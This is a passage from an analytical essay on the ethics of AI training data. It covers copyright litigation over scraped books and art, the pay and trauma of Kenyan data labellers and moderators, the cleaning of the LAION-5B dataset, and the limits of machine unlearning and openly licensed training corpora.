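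The harm of learning from illustrators' work seems to depend on how much the learner produces and what happens to it, not on whether the learner is a machine. Suppose a human prodigy looks once at every drawing on the internet, remembers them all, and paints 10,000 pictures a day in any style for a few pence each. Illustrators would lose as much income to her as to an image generator. Now suppose a retired teacher trains a small model on fifty drawings by a favourite illustrator to understand how the shading works, and shows the results to nobody. That seems no worse for the illustrator than a sketchbook full of copies.

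Yet few people would forbid the prodigy to look at drawings, because that would mean controlling what a person may see and remember. Forbidding a company to train on the same drawings costs the company money and may leave the public with a worse or more expensive tool. Those losses are real, but governments routinely impose similar ones on businesses. This version of McIntyre's point about freedom of thought holds even if illustrators suffer the same harm in both cases, because the prodigy has a much better reason to be left alone.

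On this view, a developer treats illustrators unfairly if it trains a commercial image generator on their drawings without asking and then sells a substitute for their work. The illustrators had good reason to refuse but no chance to. The complaint is weaker against a university that trains a model for research and never releases it. It is stronger against a company that takes books from pirate sites, since the company could have bought them.

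### Three American cases

American judges have considered these practices under copyright law, where the main issue is whether the copying was fair use. *ARTificial*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, warns against assuming that whatever is unethical in AI is also illegal. But the judges have had to separate several acts that the single word "theft" covers.

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in 2024. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), Judge William Alsup ruled that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books through pirate websites. Anthropic had also bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, which Alsup allowed. Under this ruling, a company could lawfully buy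 a second-hand novel and train a model on it, but could not build a permanent library of pirated copies. The plaintiffs had not claimed that Claude's answers reproduced their books.

Richard Kadrey, whose novel *Sandman Slim* left little trace in Meta's Llama models, sued Meta along with twelve other authors. They lost in June 2025 because they gave Judge Chhabria no useful evidence that Llama had harmed the market for their books. But he thought that training without permission would often be illegal, since generated books could flood the market and reduce sales of human ones. A month earlier, the US Copyright Office had similarly suggested that training might infringe copyright if the outputs "dilute the market", even if none of them resembled a particular work (Geddes, 2026, *The New Art Forgers*). Chhabria also dismissed the argument that having to pay for licences would stop the technology,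 because if books are as valuable for training as the companies say, a market in licences should develop. His decision affected only the thirteen authors, and it did not settle their separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

The third defendant, ROSS Intelligence, was a start-up that built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. A contractor for ROSS wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from judgments, and based many of the questions on headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit on 29 September that this was not fair use. ROSS had used the headnotes for much the same purpose as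 Westlaw did, and wanted to take Westlaw's customers.

ROSS argued that it used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes and trained its system to "think like a lawyer", according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. The court called the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). It saw the training as an intermediate step towards a competing service.

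ROSS's search engine answered every question by quoting public judgments, which anyone may copy, so its outputs contained none of Westlaw's writing. ROSS still lost the case because of how it had built the product and whom it competed with. But it would be strange to call one of those quotations tainted, or to tell a lawyer not to rely on it in court.

The decision may not apply directly to chatbots, because ROSS's system didn't generate new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other courts to test the reasoning in AI cases almost immediately. In November 2026, ROSS, which has closed, asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

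### Three thousand dollars a book

Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, after Alsup retired. The Associated Press puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books and says authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. She rejected objections that the payout was too small and that the lawyers were getting too much, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

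Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and its copies of those files, but it did not have to destroy any version of Claude. The settlement covers past copying of the listed books. It gives Anthropic no licence for future training, and authors can still sue if Claude reproduces their work.

Because Alsup had found the training lawful, the settlement compensates for the piracy. Suppose two novels contributed equally to a model, but the company pirated the first and bought the second used. The first novelist would share in a payment of $3,000, and the second would get nothing. The payments therefore don't reflect how much each book contributed to the model, and they do little for an author whose real objection is to the training.

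Anthropic's payment differs from a late bill because these authors never had the chance to turn down the sale. A company could still treat such payments as a cost of doing business. Suppose a licence costs $2,000 a book, and a company thinks it has a 50% chance of having to pay $3,000 for copying without one. The expected cost of copying is $1,500, so buying the licence is more expensive. A payment discourages copying only if it is well above the licence fee or the company is nearly certain to have to pay it.

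By that standard, $3,000 is hard to judge. It is a hundred times the price of a $30 hardback and four times the usual legal minimum of $750 per work, but a fiftieth of the $150,000 that an American court can award for deliberate infringement.

How much the payment repairs depends on the author. Someone who would gladly have sold a licence for less has probably got back most of what she lost, while someone who would have refused at any price has been compensated for losing that choice without getting it back. Credit might help a little. Derek Brazell of the Association of Illustrators told The Art Newspaper (2025) that companies should disclose which works they used, so that creators can receive credit and payment. Many illustrators are still trying to find out whether a company used their work at all.

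### A fox, a badger and a teapot

Suppose a developer trains an image model on scraped work by an illustrator known for her drawings of foxes. One user gets a near-copy of her most famous fox and prints it on T-shirts. Another, a publisher, types her name, gets a badger in her style, and puts it on a book cover instead of hiring her. A third user generates a picture of a teapot.

Selling T-shirts with the model's fox on them would wrong the illustrator even if she had licensed her drawings for training, because permission to train a model isn't permission to sell T-shirts. The seller commits a new wrong, or at least causes a new harm without realising it, and should stop once the illustrator points out the resemblance. The model's history explains how the picture came about, but her complaint doesn't depend on it.

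Soon after Stable Diffusion appeared in 2022, users discovered that adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist, to a prompt produced better fantasy scenes. Goetze reports that Rutkowski and other artists say they have seen less demand for their work, and that Stability AI did not disable the feature for his name until he objected publicly. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen had a different worry, because trolls had already edited her comics to add racist messages when she learned that image generators could imitate aspects of her style.

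The illustrator would have lost the same commission if a human imitator had painted the badger. She might think the imitator unoriginal, but artists are generally free to learn from one another, and nobody owns a style. She has a further complaint against the developer, because it used her drawings without asking to build something that replaces her. Losing commissions this way is what she would have wanted to prevent by refusing. In this sense, the wrong in the training reaches the output, even if the picture contains no trace of her foxes.

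If another developer had trained a model only on pictures by willing imitators, and it produced the same badger picture, the artist would lose the same money but would have no complaint about the training data. The publisher's conduct also matters, because typing a living artist's name to avoid paying her takes advantage of what the developer did. A parent who makes a badger picture for a child's bedroom, and would never have commissioned one, takes no work from anybody.

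The teapot has no special connection with her drawings. It also raises a problem for the idea that outputs inherit a wrong from training. On Chhabria's reasoning, training may be illegal because the outputs will harm the market, so the outputs help to make the training wrong. A teapot that competes with nobody doesn't contribute to that harm, so it inherits no wrong from it.

A teapot on a greeting card is different, since it may have replaced a commission. One card has little effect, but millions of such pictures could leave illustrators without work, even if none resembles anything they drew. Illustrators would have the same problem if the developer had licensed every picture it used, so this is mainly a complaint about competition, as Shoemaker says. If the card company also owes them a share of its savings because the developer copied their work, that is a separate debt.

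Most chatbot text is more like the teapot than the fox or the badger. A tenant who asks Claude for a letter to a landlord isn't competing with the novelist Andrea Bartz. Her claim over the pirated copy of her novel was against Anthropic, and she would have no reason to object to the tenant using the letter.

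## Does the exploitation of data workers pass into the model?

Any one novel probably had almost no influence on the tenant's letter. Its polite tone and tidy layout come much more from people who compared a chatbot's answers and picked the better one. Unlike the novelist, these people agreed to supply their work, so if someone wronged them, the wrong was in the terms of the job and what it did to them.

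### What data workers do

Labellers tag data with descriptions, such as marking part of a street photograph "pedestrian". Screeners mark violent or sexual material so that a company can filter it out. Raters judge a model's answers. Some of the work is specialised. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reports that people must sort and annotate thousands of examples before a model can learn to write an autopsy report.

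A rater typically sees two answers to the same question and chooses one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The scores are meant to predict what raters will choose:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. The developer then adjusts the chatbot's weights so that its answers get higher scores. The reward model can score an answer to any question, so the raters' preferences affect answers on subjects that no rater saw.

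OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors and described the results in a 2022 paper. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A scraped web page about gardening has almost no effect on a letter the model writes to a landlord, and one choice by one rater has little effect either. But together the raters changed how the model answered nearly everything. Developers now use AI models for some of the rating, so the human share is harder to estimate.

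Screeners can affect a chatbot without changing its weights. If their labels train a separate filter that blocks threats, their work only keeps those threats from reaching users.

### Pay and trauma

In January 2023, *Time* reported on workers at Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi. OpenAI had hired Sama in late 2021 to label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech, and used the labels to build a filter. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama set an hourly rate of $12.50. Four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered its other costs and that it offered counselling. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

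A newer survey suggests that low pay and disturbing material are still common. Wilson, Mair and colleagues surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers in December 2025 for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540, and about half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Eighty-nine saw graphic content, 60 of them every day. Fifty-one said they had worked directly for OpenAI, though some may have meant working on its projects through a contractor.

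The researchers found respondents through a workers' collective, which may attract people with complaints, so the figures may not describe Kenyan data workers in general. Respondents who saw more graphic content did not earn more. Employers often have to pay extra for unpleasant work, so the lack of a premium suggests that these workers either had little bargaining power or didn't know what they were agreeing to.

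Similar complaints come from richer countries. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes American data workers who earn low wages, aren't paid for time spent waiting or training, and have no mental health protection. The same workers valued the job's flexibility.

The evidence of psychological harm is strongest for people who moderate social media. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a Sama moderator, who uses the name Wabe, beginning to see friends' faces in the shadows within weeks of starting. Others said they watched horrific content eight hours a day for about $414 a month (ABC News, *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*). The *Guardian* reported in December 2024 that the psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya had examined 144 moderators involved in a lawsuit and found severe post-traumatic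 stress disorder in about 81% of them. They had volunteered for the examination and were seeking damages, so the rate among all moderators may be lower.

Some people who train chatbots may not suffer in this way. Someone who compares two soup recipes, for example, may be badly paid, but the work is unlikely to give them nightmares. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that there is little direct evidence about the people who rate answers. OpenAI recruited the InstructGPT contractors separately, so reports about Sama don't show how OpenAI treated them.

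### The Kenyan lawsuits

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022. In January 2023 Sama dismissed more than 180 moderators, according to BHRRC's *Kenya*, a case history from a business and human rights organisation. These moderators also sued, saying they had lost their jobs for trying to organise a union and that Meta's next contractor then refused to hire them.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company and that it had never employed the moderators. In June 2023 a judge ruled that Facebook was their "true employer", according to Foxglove (2023), a campaign group that supports the moderators. The Court of Appeal confirmed in September 2024 that Meta could be sued in Kenya. In April 2026 the employment court ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback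 as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026).

In a separate suit, 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, an average of 120 million each. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that one of them accuses Meta and Sama of intimidating workers and dismissing anyone who doesn't comply. Meta and Sama have defended their employment practices.

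These cases are about moderating Facebook, not training chatbots. But Sama has done both kinds of work, and a developer that hires labellers through a contractor can argue, as Meta has, that the labellers are somebody else's employees.

### Can a deal be wrong if it beats no deal?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. Some exploitation leaves its victim worse off, as slavery does. The wrong is harder to identify when both sides gain. Suppose a graduate in Nairobi can't find work, and a contractor offers her $2 an hour to label street scenes. She accepts gladly because she can now pay her rent.

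The philosophers Alan Wertheimer and Matt Zwolinski have examined an argument that this can't be worse than leaving her unemployed:

1. The contractor has a right not to hire her at all.
2. She consents to the job, both sides gain from it, and it harms nobody else.
3. Hiring her on these terms therefore can't be morally worse than not hiring her.

Zwolinski has used this reasoning to question the usual criticism of sweatshops, since a company that creates no jobs in poor countries does even less for the people there. Wertheimer was more sceptical, as are most philosophers who write about exploitation.

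One weakness is that a person can be free to refuse a relationship without being free to set whatever terms they like. Nobody has to adopt a dog, but anyone who does has to feed it properly, even if the dog would be better off hungry in a house than in a shelter. Likewise, the contractor may be free to hire nobody in Nairobi, but not to hire people there on unfair terms. Critics still have to explain what makes the terms unfair.

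They might point to the price, but an unequal split of the gain can't be the whole explanation. If an hour of labelling is worth $10 to the contractor and the graduate would accept $2, the deal creates a gain of $8. At a wage of $3, the contractor gets $7 of it and she gets $1. But the exploited person can also get the larger share. A hiker dying of thirst who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water gets nearly all the gain, because her life is worth far more to her than $1,000, yet the seller still exploits her.

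Wertheimer proposed that the fair price is the one a competitive market would set if neither side could take advantage of the other's ignorance or special vulnerability. Kuyumcuoğlu notes in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that Ruth Sample finds this test too conservative. Kenya illustrates the problem, because even a competitive market might set a very low wage when so many people are looking for work. Wilson and colleagues cite a youth unemployment rate of 67% there. Sama's founder, Leila Janah, told the BBC in 2018 that paying much more than local rates would distort the local labour market, an argument that could be a good defence by Wertheimer's standard.

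Sample and Jeremy Snyder think an employer should instead pay enough to meet a worker's basic needs. That seems a better test for someone who labels pictures full time, but it is hard to apply to someone who does it for an hour a week.

Another reply is that workers accept bad terms because unjust rules leave them nothing better. Zwolinski objects that profiting from an injustice isn't always exploitation. If an arsonist burns down a house, a builder who charges the normal price to replace it does nothing wrong. A client that played no part in making wages low in Nairobi may be like the builder, but one that threatens to leave if workers can sue it is more like a builder who persuades the police to ignore arson.

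*Kenya*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, gives some evidence of such pressure. In late 2024 the Kenyan government proposed a law under which outsourced workers could sue a contractor like Sama but not a client like Meta. The president said publicly that Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda because of its legal troubles. The Senate majority leader said the industry had asked for the change. Meta denies advocating for the bill, so it isn't clear how far Meta was responsible.

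The most convincing reply, at least for people who screen disturbing material, is that they didn't know what they were accepting. According to BHRRC, Motaung alleges that the job advertisements didn't warn applicants what the work involved. If this is true, the argument's second premise fails, because people can't properly consent to a serious risk that an employer hides from them.

The workers may not gain either. Suppose a moderator earns $414 a month instead of the $300 another job would have paid. After two years, the moderator has earned an extra $2,736. If trauma then keeps the moderator out of work for ten months, the lost income is $3,000 even at the lower wage, not counting the suffering or the cost of treatment.

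This reply doesn't help the graduate who labels street scenes, since nobody hid anything from her. Her complaint has to be about pay or the rules that keep it low, and reasonable people can disagree about whether a job at $2 an hour is exploitative or just bad. Benjamin Ferguson adds that someone exploits another person only if they believe, or ought to believe, that their gain wrongs that person. A developer can hardly claim not to have known after the 2023 reports, though the tenant probably can.

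### The same label at two wages

Suppose two people read the same sentence and correctly label it as a threat. One earns $2 an hour and can't sleep. The other earns $25, took the job after a clear warning, and can see a counsellor. Both labels enter the training program as the same number, so a developer could swap one for the other without changing the model's weights or outputs.

A worker's label clearly differs from a memorised photograph of someone who was wronged, because the label contains nothing about the worker. The label may also be accurate and useful, in which case there is nothing harmful to unlearn. Removing the effect of an underpaid worker's labels would make the filter miss more threats, and the worker would still be underpaid and unable to sleep.

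Strain might affect the ratings. An exhausted rater might skim long answers and choose short ones, for example, and a model trained on those choices might become curt. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* recommends checking for such effects but doesn't claim that any model has them. A well-paid rater could cause the same flaw, as with hurried labelling.

The raters' broad influence is also a problem for the view that taint grows with influence. On that view, a rater's low pay would taint nearly every answer a chatbot gives, while photographs of abuse in an image model's training data would hardly taint its picture of a teapot. That would be odd, because the abuse is the more serious wrong.

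Funding further exploitation is a better reason for concern. The comparison with blood diamonds fits exploited labour better than it fits scraped pictures, because a subscription may help pay for more work on the same terms, even if one customer rarely makes a difference. This objection is to the future work that the payment supports, so it would disappear if the developer raised wages and provided proper care, even though the model and its outputs would be unchanged.

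### What workers ask for

Customers who object to these conditions could stop using the product, but that can hurt workers, just as losing a client can. Sama announced in April 2026 that it would lay off 1,108 people after Meta ended a major contract, the Ohio station WHIO reported. In *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, the labour rights group Equidem accuses Meta of walking away instead of correcting the harm. A successful boycott could likewise eliminate jobs and leave nobody paying for treatment. Zwolinski is right that taking away a bad option doesn't give anyone a better one. Universities acting together could reduce that risk by promising to return once conditions improved.

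Back pay is easier to arrange for data workers than licence fees are for illustrators, because a contractor knows whom it employed and for how many hours. It might also be cheap. OpenAI's contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000, enough for 16,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. Adding $3 an hour to the workers' take-home pay would have cost $48,000, ignoring tax. OpenAI could easily have afforded that, and it would have more than doubled the income of someone earning $2 an hour.

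Paying moderators for past hours doesn't treat their psychological injuries. In 2023 the Kenyan court issued an interim order requiring Meta to "provide proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care" to moderators, according to *Trauma Experienced by Staff at Nairobi Facebook Hub recognised in Legal Ruling*. Such care needs to extend beyond the job because nightmares can continue after it ends. An employer that pays for treatment also has a reason to prevent injuries, for instance by limiting how long anyone spends on violent material.

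Better contracts would help future data workers. They could require a clear warning before hiring, paid waiting and training time, and the right to switch tasks without losing money. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) lists standards for data work, including the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute. The card company could refuse to buy from any developer whose contractors don't meet these standards, which would help labellers more than going back to hand-drawn teapots.

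This is close to what the workers want. In May 2023 more than 150 moderators who had worked for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union to defend their rights and improve their conditions. Kenyan labellers have their own Data Labelers Association, which is campaigning against low pay (Koebler 2026, *'AI Is African Intelligence'*). In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, whose director represents workers in the Kenyan cases, called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter rules for outsourcing (Ngugi 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

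## Can removing data, or unlearning it, clean a model?

The data workers are asking for money, medical care and better contracts, and deleting their labels would give them none of these. People whose photographs or drawings are in a dataset may want something different. The abuse survivor who is suing xAI wants the company to destroy any illegal material it holds. A developer can delete an item from its dataset or block certain outputs without changing the model. To change the model, the developer has to retrain all or part of it without the item, or adjust the finished weights.

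### Cleaning LAION-5B

Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version of LAION-5B, came out in August 2024, eight months after Thiel's report. LAION (2024) describes the cleaning in detail. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain supplied 2.2 million hashes of known abuse material, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied 14 million, and Thiel added 3,114 from the Stanford research. LAION had hashed its own pictures in early 2023 to guard against people swapping the pictures behind the links, so it could check those hashes against the lists without opening any pictures.

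LAION removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 in Thiel's report. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because the photographs, though legal, might expose private details about children.

Publishing the cleaned list, which still has about 5.5 billion links, created a new risk. Anyone who compared it with the old one might have found the missing links and used them as a directory of abuse images. But LAION had also removed about 65 million other links, which its software rated as almost certainly unsafe and which had suspicious wording in their captions, so the illegal links are hidden among them.

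LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit, since many of the links are probably dead, and says the figure refutes estimates of many thousands. That overstates what the figure shows, because an abuse photograph that nobody has reported, or that someone has resized, would not match the hashes LAION used and could still be in the dataset. LAION once said of its original filters that there was "no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media, and the same is true of the new version.

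Cleaning LAION's list of links had no effect on models that developers had already trained. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* names Stable Diffusion and Midjourney among the image generators that used LAION's data. Those models work from their weights alone, and deleting a link doesn't change the weights. A laboratory that had already downloaded the linked pictures also still had its copies.

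LAION urged laboratories to switch to the new version and published data that lets them clean older copies. Laboratories that do either can improve their next models. LAION also stopped distributing links to known child abuse images, which would have kept harming the children in them even if nobody had ever trained a model.

### Training again

The surest way to remove an item's effect is to train a new model without it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers call this the "gold standard", but it is often too expensive for a large model because the developer has to start training over. Deletion requests also keep arriving, and California's privacy law generally gives a business 45 days to answer one, or 90 with an extension. Few developers could retrain a large model that often.

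The developer also has to find every copy. If an illustrator's drawing of a fox appears on her website, on a fan page and on a T-shirt in somebody's holiday photograph, deleting the website copy leaves the other two. But deleting the holiday photograph also removes another person's picture, which that person may be happy for the developer to use.

In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which reduces the computation needed to retrain a model.

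1. It divides them into 20 shards of 50,000, with each photograph in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard.
3. It feeds in each shard as 50 slices of 1,000 photographs, saving a copy of the weights before every new slice.
4. When someone uses the system, the 20 models vote on the answer.
5. When someone wants a photograph removed, the developer goes back to the copy saved before that photograph's slice and retrains that one model from there.

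The photograph was not in the other 19 models' training data, so they can stay as they are. The resulting system is as free of the photograph as a fully retrained one. Researchers call this exact unlearning.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested this arrangement of 20 shards and 50 slices. On a dataset of purchases, it handled eight removal requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. On another simple dataset, it handled 18 requests 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, which was much harder, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and top-five accuracy (how often the correct label is among the system's top five guesses) fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on other pictures reduced the drop in accuracy, but SISA cannot remove the pictures used to train that earlier model.

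The savings also shrink as requests accumulate. Removing 20 photographs chosen at random affects about 13 of the 20 shards, and removing 60 affects about 19. SISA therefore suits a developer with permission for nearly all its pictures and a few contributors who change their minds. It does little for a developer that never asked permission, because the pictures taken without it are in every shard. A developer that can identify the doubtful pictures before training could put them all in one shard, but it could also leave them out.

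Developers have to plan for SISA before training begins, so it can't help existing models either. Bourtoule and colleagues also tested it on models that choose between labels. Twenty such models can easily vote on whether a picture shows a cat, but it is less clear how to combine the outputs of twenty models that generate images.

### Adjusting the weights

Approximate unlearning usually starts from the finished model and changes its weights. One common method runs training backwards on the unwanted items, making the model worse at predicting them, while training it normally on other items to preserve its other abilities. Another method, described in *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024), goes back to a copy of the weights saved during the original training and continues training without the unwanted items. It then adds random noise to the final weights, which helps hide any remaining trace of those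 items.

To judge whether such a method has worked, researchers ask whether anyone could tell the result from a model that never had the data. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different weights, and it isn't enough to compare the unlearned model with one retrained model. The usual definition compares probabilities. A method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if both of these conditions hold for every set S of possible models:

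Pr[U is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R is in S] + δ

Pr[R is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U is in S] + δ

U is the unlearned model, R is a model retrained without the data, Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. S is a set of possible models, such as all those that can reproduce a certain photograph. Epsilon (ε) limits how many times more likely a result can be for one kind of model than for the other, and delta (δ) allows a small extra difference. If both are zero, unlearning is exact.

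Suppose a test for whether a model has memorised a woman's photograph wrongly flags 2% of models retrained without the photograph. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.0001, then e^ε is about 1.105, and the test can flag at most 2.22% of unlearned models. With the same δ, the limit rises to about 40% if ε is 3 and about 99% if ε is 5, at which point the guarantee gives her almost no protection.

The definition leaves a morally important gap because *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) applies it only to the model a developer publishes. The developer may also have to keep private information that would not meet the same standard. Nobody outside the company could then detect the woman's photograph, but the company might still hold something derived from it.

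### What the audits found

Most research on unlearning tests methods by experiment instead of proving that they satisfy the definition, according to *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024). In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) designed an experiment to catch methods that fail. They took a pool of candidate items, trained a small model on a random half along with other data, and used an unlearning method to remove that half. A program then examined the resulting model and guessed which candidates had been in the training data. If the method worked, the program would do little better than chance. The more often it guessed correctly, the larger ε had to be.

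On CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled pictures, running training backwards had an ε of at least 79.5, and training the model further on the remaining pictures had an ε of at least 81.5. An ε of 80 allows one result to be about 10^34 times more likely than the other, which is no protection. The worst method, at 142.5, used a version of the Hessian formula for estimating influence. The proof that it works assumes the training loss has a simple bowl shape, but a neural network's loss doesn't.

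The results also varied between datasets. On text from Shakespeare's plays, running training backwards looked nearly perfect, because the auditors could show only that its ε was at least 0.17.

Two methods whose mathematical guarantees do cover neural networks, rewind-to-delete and model clipping, did much better on the pictures, with bounds close to zero for realistic settings. These results are encouraging, but this kind of audit can only expose a failure. For model clipping, the bound stayed near zero even when the researchers loosened the guarantee to an ε of 100,000, so the audit may have been too weak to find anything. The models were also tiny, and the picture model was right only about 55% of the time.

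Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested language models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 texts and tried to remove 200 of them. A method had to pass three tests on the same model:

- a standard statistical test could not tell the removed texts from texts the model had never seen;
- the model's predictions of the removed texts got worse by at least half as much as retraining would make them, with little change for the other texts;
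- perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by no more than 10% on the other texts.

On a dataset of research abstracts, models retrained without the 200 texts passed every test in all three runs. Gulati and Wunder tried three approximate methods with various settings, and none passed all the tests at once. They ran one method at seven strengths. At four of these, the model did well on the first test, but only because the method had damaged it so badly that it could hardly predict any text, and so it showed no sign of having seen a particular one. Its perplexity rose to between about 13 times and 49 million times the previous level.

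The first test can also mislead in the other direction. On a dataset of books, even the retrained models, which were never fine-tuned on the removed texts, failed it. One model scored 0.257, where 0.5 means that the test finds no difference between the removed books and the comparison books. When the researchers chose comparison books from the same source as the removed ones, the score became 0.523, because the original test had been picking up differences between the two sets of books.

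These experiments covered only fine-tuning, so they don't show that approximate methods fail on every model. But unlearning is harder to test on data from a model's original training, because outsiders often can't find out what was in that data and can't afford to retrain the model for comparison.

Many earlier successes also depended on easy tests. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" for too many different things. TOFU, a popular benchmark, compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, but some later studies that use it leave out the comparison and count any failure to give the expected answer as forgetting. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score in those studies. Another benchmark, WMDP, measures whether a model does worse on questions about dangerous subjects, but doesn't specify any training data to remove.

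*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that results are distorted when a benchmark tests unlearning on material the model never learned. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) concludes that a model's behaviour alone may not show that unlearning has succeeded. This matters in practice because Yoon and colleagues cite several studies in which apparently unlearned material came back.

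Removing data can also reveal what was removed. Gulati and Wunder compared models from before and after retraining and could rank the removed texts above the rest almost perfectly. If one text had been removed for every hundred that stayed, they estimate that between 37% and 79% of the texts flagged by their two best methods would be texts that had been removed. If a model's weights are public, anyone can keep both versions. Someone with a collection of candidate pictures might then be able to work out which ones people had asked the developer to delete.

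### Blocking outputs

A filter checks each picture after the model produces it, without changing the model's weights, and the user sees the picture only if it passes. This costs far less than retraining and can stop some outputs that would hurt people. But to recognise a picture of a particular woman, the filter needs information about what she looks like, so the company has to keep some of what she may have wanted it to delete. A filter also protects only the service it belongs to, not copies of the weights that other people have downloaded.

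Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and lawyers, think policymakers expect too much from all these techniques. Official reports and research papers suggest that unlearning could protect privacy, prevent copyright infringement and keep dangerous knowledge out of models. The group argues that removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs are different aims, and that achieving one doesn't achieve the other.

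A filter doesn't remove anything from the weights, and even removing training data may not prevent an output. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. These included people's own holiday photographs from places like Disney World, and the model can draw something that looks very like Mickey Mouse. Similarly, a model might guess a woman's health from what it learned about people like her, even if nothing about her was in the training data.

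Neither removing data nor unlearning it can control what people do with an innocent-looking output, and both can have side effects. A developer that tried to remove everything connected with Spider-Man might damage the model's ability to draw parodies, spiders and other heroes in red and blue.

Some of these problems may shrink as the techniques improve, but even perfect unlearning would only make a model behave like one that was never trained on the unlicensed pictures. CommonCanvas is such a model, and it still draws the mouse. Bogen and colleagues conclude that judges and policymakers should treat unlearning as one reasonable effort among others, not as full compliance with the law.

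### Could developers have done without the data?

None of these remedies would be needed if developers had used only material they were entitled to use. To test how far that approach could go for text, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built *The Common Pile v0.1*, a collection of eight terabytes of writing and code that was either in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose. The 30 sources include research papers, patents, court decisions, old books and Wikipedia. They trained two versions of Comma, a model with 7 billion weights, on the collection and compared them with models of similar size on eleven tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming.

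| Model | Training text, in tokens | Only open or public-domain text | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | No | 53.4 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | No | 54.5 |
| Comma, shorter training | 1 trillion | Yes | 54.7 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | No | 55.8 |
| Comma, longer training | 2 trillion | Yes | 57.4 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | No | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | No | 71.3 |

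Comma did as well as models from 2023 and 2024 that had the same amount of training. It was much better than most of them at programming, but worse at predicting how everyday situations continue, perhaps because open text includes few personal blogs or pages about hobbies. Qwen3 was far ahead, but it had at least 18 times as much training. There is too little good open text to match that amount easily. Even Comma's longer training run required repeating some sources up to 16 times.

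A stricter comparison is less favourable to open data. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained identical models on nine datasets. Comma's dataset and another openly licensed one did worse than every carefully selected dataset with mixed or unclear licences.

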